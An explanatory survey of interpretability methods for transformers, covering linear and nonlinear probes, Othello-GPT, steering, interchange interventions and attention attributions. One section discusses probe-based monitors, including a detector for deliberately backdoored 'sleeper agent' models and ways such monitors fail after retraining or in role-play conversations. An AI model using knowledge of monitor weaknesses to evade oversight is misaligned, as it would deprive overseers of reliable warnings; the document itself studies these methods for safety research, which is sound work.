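The right power for a probe studying how a transformer stores what it knows depends on which part of the model might read the feature. A linear probe tests what a single neuron or attention head could pick out, but a whole MLP layer may read features that only an MLP probe detects. Reporting both makes sense, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does for small models trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. The MLP probe scored 0.969 where the linear probe scored 0.961, and 0.525 where the linear probe scored only 0.560, so the low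 linear score was not due to the probe being linear. In the best-known case of a failed linear probe, by contrast, the MLP probe did far better.

### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on records of Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It learns to predict the next legal move from a list of earlier moves such as "A4", without being given the rules or shown a board.

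After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The model had not simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, and that copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

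Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with 27–29% on a network with random weights. MLP probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the random network, MLP probes were wrong on about 26%, so they could not have been computing the board from the moves on their own. They concluded that the model represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

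Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained weights but relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours". The model predicts moves for black and white in turn, and both play by the same rules, so legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The new labels raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75% to 99%.

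A little algebra shows why. For a square with a disc on it, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc is then

c = m · t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose that the activation contains m and t as separate directions. A linear probe computes a·m + b·t + k for some numbers a, b and k. To identify black discs, the result must be positive when m and t are both 1 and when both are −1. These two results add up to 2k, so k must be positive. To identify white discs, the result must be negative in the two cases where m and t differ. Those two results also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions. An MLP probe can, for example by computing

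c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

So the MLP probe seems to have succeeded by combining two linear features itself. The 75% accuracy also fits this account. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

Both sets of results are correct, but they concern different features. A linear probe on Othello-GPT can recover whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, but not the disc's colour. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only against a linear representation of the feature it was trained to predict. This makes the strong claim that all features are directions harder to refute, since its defenders can always suggest that the researchers chose the wrong feature. The claim is empty unless they have an independent reason to prefer the new feature. For Othello-GPT,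 they can point out that the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, and that the model's predictions change as expected when researchers edit the corresponding direction.

Li and colleagues had already made such edits with their MLP probe. They adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, repeated this at each later layer, and checked whether the model now predicted the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method also worked on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

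Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours", multiplied by a constant, to the residual stream at each layer instead of using gradient descent. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors compared with 0.11 for the older method.

Researchers also used the directions to trace part of the computation. If a first-layer attention head copies the move "A4" to later positions, its OV circuit should write a vector that represents "A4 is no longer empty". The vectors these heads write had an average cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probe's "empty" directions, so they point in roughly the opposite direction. Other heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

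But the board does not explain everything the model does. If the model always worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the complete board should become decodable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves increasingly became decodable before the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors. The researchers therefore suggested that the model uses several circuits at once, including simpler ones that do not need the whole board when few empty squares are left.

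### Decodable but not used

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Even a model with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where they reached 91%.

To test whether the models used the board, the researchers took two possible next moves from the same position. They edited the activation after one move until it corresponded to the board after the other, and compared the resulting predictions. In the eight-layer model, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect at the last two layers, although the probe's accuracy there was 99.5%. The edit did not work at all in the one-layer models, so they did not use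 the board even though it was decodable.

The architecture probably explains much of this. In a one-layer model, only the unembedding and any final normalisation come after the activation that the researchers probed. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, which a linear map cannot compute from the separate squares. The model had no later layer that could turn the board into legal moves, so it must have computed its moves in some other way. In the large model, a board that remains decodable in the last layers may likewise be left over from a computation that has already finished.

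Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both the same pattern and its opposite in a vision transformer. They trained the model to count the black shapes in images that contained one to ten of them. The model divides each image into patches, each with its own activation, and gives its answer from an extra position called the CLS token. They copied activations from one image into the model's processing of another and checked whether the answer changed.

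In the last layers, linear probes decoded the total count from object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations into another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on these patches, yet copying the activations could change the answer. For example, when the researchers replaced the activation of the object in a one-object image with that of the same object in a two-object image, the model answered "two". The count became decodable from the CLS token in the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the last layers.

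The result for the last layers is again what we would expect, because the information in a patch can affect the answer only if attention can still move it to the CLS token. In the middle layers, a researcher who relied on linear probes would have overlooked activations that affect the answer. However, the copied activations did not carry an exact count. With three or four objects, copying often restored only part of the missing number. Because Huang and Chang used only linear probes, some of the information may also have been present in a nonlinear form.

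In a language model, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for true and false statements. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and took its activations at layer 20. To see what the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If the autoencoder's feature i has the direction dᵢ and the value fᵢ, the reading of a probe with weights w is approximately

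w · x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how strongly the probe weights each one. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features were the same in both rankings, though chance would produce fewer than one.

They then removed groups of features from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both rankings changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on up to 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

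These numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The researchers chose the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, so we would expect removing them to have a larger effect. When they chose features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the three figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The ranking by w · dᵢ also ignores how active a feature is, even though a feature with a value near zero contributes almost nothing to the probe's reading, whatever its weight. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the largest weights. The experiment is thus better evidence against interpreting a probe from its weights alone than against the claim that the model uses what the probe reads.

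### Features that take up little of the activation

A probe also needs labels, so researchers can only look for features they have already thought of. One way around this is to search for the directions along which the activations vary most, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead.

An MLP was trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs, and it learned to answer both perfectly on new data. The answer to the easy question is a linear function of the inputs, while the answer to the hard one is highly nonlinear. A linear classifier computes both answers from the network's last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. A plot of the layer's main directions of variation shows clear clusters for the easy feature but no visible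 trace of the hard one.

The order of learning explains part of the difference. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the difference. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other, which spreads the feature over more dimensions.

A linear probe with the right labels would find the hard feature, since the network's own output layer reads it linearly. The bias therefore affects which features researchers discover, but it isn't evidence against linear representation. If researchers mostly find the features that dominate the variance, a catalogue of directions could look nearly complete while leaving out much of what the model computes. Interventions alone don't solve this, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found.

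Lampinen and colleagues also use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, to show how unreadable the numbers in a computation can be. In a simple scheme that supports only multiplication, we encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8 and the number 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the encryption of 8, and 8 is the product of 2 and 4. The encrypted versions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 8, 27, 31 and 26, so no linear function recovers the original numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption supports any algebraic calculation.

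A system can therefore compute reliably with values that no linear probe could read, so a model need not store a feature in a readable form to compute with it. Lampinen and colleagues note that computing on encrypted values is usually too slow to be practical, and that similar constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats. Whether language models store their features in a readable form in practice is an empirical question.

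### Directions that change their meaning

Even a carefully tested direction may stop tracking the same feature in a new context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activation at the answer itself so they could compare "yes" and "no" for every question. For each set of questions, they computed a margin, which is positive if the probe scores the factual answers higher overall and negative if it scores them lower.

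Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed when a prompt declared an "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, so the probe had apparently measured something closer to "the answer that is expected here" than to "the factual answer". They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data and got a probe that worked with and without the reversal.

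They then tested the improved probe in longer conversations. In one, the model appears to start claiming that it is conscious. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the margin became negative. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

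Lampinen and colleagues think the results fit a model that is playing a role better than one whose beliefs have changed. If so, the "factual" direction might track what is true relative to the current role, much as the linear feature in Othello-GPT was relative to the player about to move. Some feature would then still have a fixed direction, but "factual" would be the wrong label for it. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after the answer, their results don't show whether the direction influences what the model says. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

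Further training can instead preserve the information but change its direction. Nabi compared the base model with a publicly available version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A probe fitted to the new version still separated reasoning from recall with an AUROC of 1.00, but the directions of the old and new probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. This result comes from one small model and one easily separated set of questions, so it shows only that such a change can happen.

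### When a readout is enough

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the model uses the information a probe reads. If we only want a warning before a model does something harmful, any reliable signal is enough. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes for early detection and for audits for sensitive information, but reject probes alone as evidence about mechanisms.

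MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally in most contexts but harmfully after a trigger. In one such model, the trigger was a prompt that gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The team took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". The resulting direction identified triggered prompts with an AUROC of over 99%, although the examples used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

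The result is striking for such a simple method, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the model uses the direction. But the high score may partly reflect how the researchers made these models. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves suggested that the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions would separate the two cases. A harmful tendency that arises during ordinary training might change the activations less.

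A monitor also has to keep working in situations its designers did not test. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, a monitor for false statements would have failed on exactly the topics where the model had begun to make strange claims. The change that Nabi found suggests that designers should refit a monitor, or at least retest it, after each round of training. Barez and colleagues advise against judging a model's safety from probing results alone. Evidence that the model relies on a direction would give us some reason to expect the signal to last, because the model could not drop the information without changing its behaviour. But it could still move the information to another direction, so even a monitor that reads a direction the model uses needs regular testing.

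## Changing an activation to see whether the model uses it

Researchers change an activation to find out whether later layers use a feature that a probe can read. They can remove a direction, add one, or replace part of the activation with the corresponding part from another run.

### Removing a direction

Let v be a direction of length 1. To remove it from an activation x, we subtract the component of x along v:

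x′ = x − (x · v) v

The new activation has a dot product of zero with v, so a linear probe whose weights point along v gives the same output for every input. If removing a feature this way makes the model worse at a task, the model was presumably using that feature. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this approach amnesic probing.

A drop in performance can have another cause, however, because features overlap. Take the two features from the earlier example, with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), values 2 and 1, and the activation (2.6, 0.8). The probe vector for the first feature was (1, −0.75). Removing that direction gives the activation (1.32, 1.76). The reading of the first feature falls from 2 to 0, as intended, but the reading of the second rises from 1 to 2.2. We could avoid this by subtracting the first feature's own vector, scaled by the probe's reading:

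(2.6, 0.8) − 2 · (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8)

This leaves exactly the second feature with value 1. But it requires both the probe vector and the feature vector, and training a probe yields only the probe vector.

Researchers often remove random directions as a control. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with any particular feature, so the control can reveal general damage but may miss damage to closely related features. A lack of effect is also ambiguous because language models can sometimes compensate for a removed component, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parasite Features*.

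### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. In contrastive activation addition, a common method, v is the average activation on examples that show some behaviour minus the average on examples that do not.

Steering works unevenly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. Tan and colleagues (2024) had found that steering often shifts the average answer in the intended direction but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Some behaviours did not respond to steering.

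Braun found that steering is more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative training activations point in similar directions, and when the two groups are well separated along v. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

This would count against a linear representation of those behaviours, but there are other possible explanations. A set of questions may mix several behaviours under one label, each with its own direction, in which case the differences between examples would also point in different directions. And because the later layers are nonlinear, the same shift can affect one input much more than another, even if the feature has a fixed direction.

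Successful steering does not identify the direction the model uses either. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt, and they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. We would expect this if each vector had a large enough component along some direction that later layers use. Steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a change along v. It is weaker evidence that they rely on v in ordinary runs, especially when a large α pushes the activation far from any value that ordinary text produces.

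### Swapping part of an activation between two runs

An interchange intervention avoids arbitrary values of α by taking the new value from a real run. We run the model on a base input and a source input, then run it on the base input again with part of its activation replaced by the corresponding part from the source run. If we have a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, we can make the same replacement in that algorithm and compare its output with the model's.

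Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network on which we can do this by hand. It receives four numbers and has to decide whether the statements "x₁ = x₂" and "x₃ = x₄" have the same truth value. The hypothesised algorithm first works out each equality and then compares the results. The network's first layer has four neurons:

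h = (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃))

The first two add up to p = |x₁ − x₂| and the last two to q = |x₃ − x₄|. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. If exactly one of the pairs is equal, y is 0.01 times the difference in the other pair, so the answer is "no". If both are equal or both unequal, y is 0, unless one difference is more than 199 times the other.

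To test whether the first two neurons store the left equality, we copy them from the source run into the base run.

| Run | Input | Neurons | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 2, 4, 8) | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.04 | no |
| Source | (1, 3, 5, 5) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.02 | no |
| Base with two neurons from the source | (2, 2, 4, 8) | (0, 2, 0, 4) | 0 | yes |

The algorithm gives the same result. It takes "unequal" for the left pair from the source and "unequal" for the right pair from the base. These truth values match, so the answer is "yes". Neither original run gives this answer. Copying all four neurons would have reproduced the source's "no", which would not have shown where the network stores whether the left pair is equal.

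In a language model, the relevant part of the activation may not line up with individual neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, therefore learns which subspace to swap. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it, the method trains a matrix R with d rows and k columns, where the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The swap is

x′ = x_base + (x_source − x_base) R Rᵀ

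Multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. In the example, d is 4, k is 2, and the columns of R are the axes of the first two neurons. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = (test pairs on which the model's output after the swap equals the algorithm's) / (all test pairs)

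A high score is evidence that the model uses the variable, because changing this part of the activation has the effect that the algorithm predicts. It doesn't show that the model stores the variable as a single direction scaled by a value. The swap replaces everything in the subspace at once, so the variable can have any format within it. The small network stores "the left pair is equal" as two neurons that are both zero, and a variable arranged in a circle within a plane would also pass the test.

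### Pathways that the model leaves idle

Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed how a subspace swap can succeed even though the model does not use the feature. Suppose that later layers ignore a direction u, along which the activation is −1 for the base and +1 for the source, and that a direction w, at right angles to u, strongly affects the output but has the value 0 for every ordinary input. Swapping either one alone has no effect on the output, because later layers ignore u and both runs have the same value along w.

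Now swap along the direction halfway between them, v = (u + w)/√2. The two activations differ by 2u, so the swap adds

(2u · v) v = √2 v = u + w

This moves the activation by 1 along w, and the output changes. Only w affects the output, and in an ordinary run it has no connection to u, the only direction that distinguishes the inputs. The change in output therefore wrongly suggests that the model uses the feature.

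Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such a result is not necessarily an illusion. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise the argument, a genuine feature's direction need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Most vectors have some component that the next weight matrix maps to zero, so the model can still use a feature whose direction has such a component.

The reply shows that we cannot dismiss a swap just because part of its direction has no effect on the output. But Makelov and colleagues' example is also unusual in that w never varies on ordinary inputs. We can therefore split the learned direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and check whether the first part already differs between the base and source runs. If it does not, the swap has activated a pathway the model was not using.

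### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to find the part of the activation that it swaps. We can use any invertible function φ as the alignment map instead of a rotation. We apply φ to both activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to an activation. If a model stores a variable in a curved format, a nonlinear φ might find it where a rotation would not.

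The danger is that φ may do the algorithm's work itself. Suppose that a network computes the left equality L and the final answer A, but never computes the right equality R. Write true as 1 and false as −1, so that A = L · R. The map

(L, A) → (L, L · A)

is invertible, and its second coordinate equals R, because L · L = 1. If we set that coordinate to a new value r, the inverse map changes the network's answer to L · r, which is exactly what the algorithm predicts. All such interventions succeed, although the network has no separate step that computes R.

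Geiger and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that one system can have several causal descriptions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions is not enough to establish where the network represents each variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is an alignment map with which every swap between real inputs gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

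- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The network is input-injective, which means that different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- The network is output-surjective, which means that at every layer, for each possible output, some activation would make the later layers rank that output strictly first.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
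- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Injectivity means that each activation identifies the input that produced it. Only countably many activations occur on actual inputs, and the real numbers are uncountable, so φ can encode each activation so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the activation. Each coordinate then contains all the information in the input, including the value of any variable in the algorithm.

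Swapping one coordinate combines part of the source's code with the rest of the base's code. If the inputs differ, no unmodified run produces this combination, so we are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The combination determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. Output-surjectivity guarantees that some activation leads to that output, and the proof shows that there are uncountably many such activations. We can therefore send the combination to an unused one, which keeps φ invertible.

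In effect, φ is an infinite lookup table that determines the right answer for every swap and selects an activation that produces it. Injectivity gives φ the information it needs about the input, and surjectivity ensures that the network can produce each answer.

Both assumptions are fairly plausible for language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are almost certainly injective if one ignores rounding. Surjectivity can fail because a model's final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The more important limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

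### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether such maps can be learned, comparing rotations with invertible neural networks of various sizes. One task was a larger version of the equality problem, with four-dimensional vectors in place of single numbers. In trained three-layer networks, rotations matched the algorithm with two equalities well in the earlier layers but much less well in the third. The nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly at every layer. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an accuracy of over 80% in the best of five attempts.

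They also used indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person named first or second in the opening sentence is giving the object away. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so they also fall outside the theorem, which assumes a network that can do it.

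The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This pattern suggests that training puts the relevant information into a simpler format. However, rotations were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

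Another experiment tested the maps on networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to evaluate a logical formula that can be written in two equivalent ways:

(a and b) or (b and c) = b and (a or c)

One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" as intermediate steps, while the other computes b and "a or c". The researchers trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate values in fixed neurons of the second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's. With rotations, the algorithm the network used scored nearly perfectly at that layer, while the alternative scored only about 75% or 65%. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly.

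This is good evidence that a restricted map can identify the right algorithm where a more flexible one cannot. But the researchers had placed the variables in fixed neurons, where a rotation can easily find them. The experiment did not test whether rotations would identify the right algorithm in a network that stored its variables nonlinearly.

### What should limit the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction, the framework behind these tests, is uninformative about a network unless we assume something about how networks encode information. If we allow any map, we can find whatever we look for, but restricting ourselves to linear maps may make us miss nonlinear variables. They call this the nonlinear representation dilemma.

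Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that an early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to those of the computation. Later arguments convinced many philosophers that this made it trivial to claim that a system carries out a computation, and that they needed stricter criteria. Linearity is one possible criterion, but the theorem gives no reason to choose it over others.

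One alternative is to penalise complexity, much as Voita and Titov did for probes. A nonlinear map would then be acceptable if it gained enough accuracy to justify its size. In Pythia, smaller maps became sufficient as training went on, which suggests that the size of the necessary map is informative. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth.

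Finite nonlinear maps also have limits. For the equality task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that copies the first vector and does all the comparisons later. No map they tried scored much above 50%, although further tests suggested that the activations did contain the vector. They attribute the failure to the maps' limited size. A limit on size can therefore rule out an algorithm, but a low score may reflect the map's limits more than how the network works.

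Random networks provide a useful control. If a map scores 100% on both a trained model and a random one, its score on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. We can look for a map, linear or not, that succeeds only on the trained model.

Testing the maps on names that were not used to train them makes the control more informative, because a nonlinear map can then distinguish a trained model from a random one. In the main experiments on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a successful map for the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect, and the rotation was reasonably accurate.

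But testing on new inputs is not always enough. In the equality task, the test inputs were already new random vectors, and the nonlinear map still scored over 80% on a random network. The logical formula task also used new random vectors, and tests with nonlinear maps still could not distinguish the two algorithms. The test has to change whatever the map might have relied on, such as the set of names, and we may not know in advance what that is. Even if the map succeeds on new names, a map for a rival algorithm might have succeeded too.

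### Linear maps can mislead too

Limiting the map to linear functions is not enough either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested an algorithm that no competent English speaker would use, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The algorithm predicts "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter".

Suppose that an activation has one coordinate for gender and another for number, and that the model predicts a plural verb if the second is positive. The sentence about the man has the activation (−1, −1) and the one about the woman (1, −1), since both subjects are singular. If we swap along a direction at an angle θ to the gender axis, the number coordinate rises by 2 cos θ sin θ, which is never more than 1. The swap can bring it to 0 but not above. A general linear map can read with one vector and write with another,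 as long as their dot product is 1. If it reads with (1, 0) and writes along (1, 2), the swap gives

(−1, −1) + 2 · (1, 2) = (1, 3)

and the model now predicts "are". The map has connected gender to number, although the model does not.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. The model uses the number direction all the time, unlike the idle direction in Makelov and colleagues' example. They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the activations in each group lie close enough together. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation can create one. In Pythia 1B, they found a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number, using a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

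The same thing can happen with an algorithm more plausible than that rule about English. To add 27 and 64, we sum the ones digits to get 11 and carry a 1 to the tens. If a model stores the carry as a variable, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry. The slightly more flexible map produced the predicted changes.

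Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved activations to points across the plane found with the map. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the feature, the corresponding directions could be aligned. They also found that swapping the carry could change the answer by amounts other than 10, which shouldn't happen if the model uses that feature as a carry.

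Finally, they removed the whole plane from the activation. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unmodified model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Nearly half of all pairs of digits produce a carry, so we would expect a much larger drop if the model depended on this plane to carry. Later layers might have compensated for some of the damage, but together with the geometry, the result makes it unlikely that the map had found the model's own carry variable. Llama may still represent the carry nonlinearly. Finding that representation would require a more flexible map, which could also more easily fit a carry variable that the model doesn't have.

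## Attention: a computation on pairs of positions

Most of the probes and interventions described so far target a feature in a single activation. An attention head works on pairs of activations, one at the position it writes to and one at a position it might read from. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that we can study a head's QK and OV circuits separately. Since the OV circuit is linear once the attention weights are fixed, the nonlinear part of the head is the calculation of those weights.

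### One head and two candidate positions

Take a head at "is" in "The capital of France is", and suppose that it can attend only to "France" and "of". The activation at "is" contains the feature "a country matters here" with value f, and the activation at "France" contains "this is a country" with value g. Suppose also that W_QK connects these two features with a strength of 1 and ignores everything else. The score for "France" is then f · g and the score for "of" is 0, so softmax gives "France" the weight

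exp(f · g) / (exp(f · g) + 1)

| f | g | Score for "France" | Weight on "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |

Neither feature has a fixed effect on the weight. Raising g from 0 to 2 shifts 0.38 of the attention to "France", but raising it from 2 to 4 shifts only another 0.10. Doubling both features from 1 to 2 quadruples the score. If f is 0, changing g has no effect.

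The OV circuit is simpler. If the weight on "France" is held at 0.88, doubling any feature at "France" doubles how much of it the head copies. But in an actual run, doubling a feature that the QK circuit also reads would change the weight too.

### What a probe at one position misses

The weight on "France" also depends on the scores at every other position. If the score for "of" rose from 0 to 4, the weight on "France" would fall from 0.98 to 0.50. Fifty competing positions with a score of 0 each would lower it to 0.52. The activations that entered the head at "is" and "France" could be identical in all these cases, so probes on them would give identical readings.

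Even without competitors, a linear probe cannot detect whether two features match. Suppose f and g are each 1 or −1, so the score is positive when they agree and negative when they differ. As with disc colour in Othello-GPT, no linear probe can recover the product fg, even if we give it both activations side by side. A probe can recover f and g separately, but we would have to look at W_QK to learn that the head multiplies them.

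*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) gives a good example from an attention head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a" earlier in the text with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Activations in such a model do not depend on later tokens, so the activation at "a" was the same in both runs, and no probe there, linear or otherwise, could have detected the change.

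The reason was a feature rather than the word "a" itself. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. The head under study tends to attend between places that do not belong together. To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one did not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, and they think they have found only part of what the head does.

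A probe in a later layer can often detect what a head has copied, but it would not show why the head attended to one position rather than another.

### Writing the score as a sum of feature pairs

To explain the score, we can write both activations as sums of feature vectors. Let fₐ be the values of the features at position i and g_b the values at position j. Multiplying out the score gives

sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b · (vₐ W_QK v_bᵀ) / √d_h

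Each term belongs to a pair of features. The part with W_QK depends only on the weights and the feature vectors, while fₐ and g_b depend on the text (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026). We can therefore see which pairs a head could respond to before running the model on any prompt.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call these terms QK attributions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their earlier method at Anthropic traced how features influence each other but treated the attention weights as constants. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it connected the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but could not explain why the model had attended to that word.

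To get the features, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. These autoencoders leave a reconstruction error and include a constant bias vector, so the full sum also contains error and bias terms. Softmax cancels any term that depends only on the query position, because it changes all the competing scores equally. But a term that combines the query-side bias with a key-side feature shifts attention toward certain positions regardless of the query.

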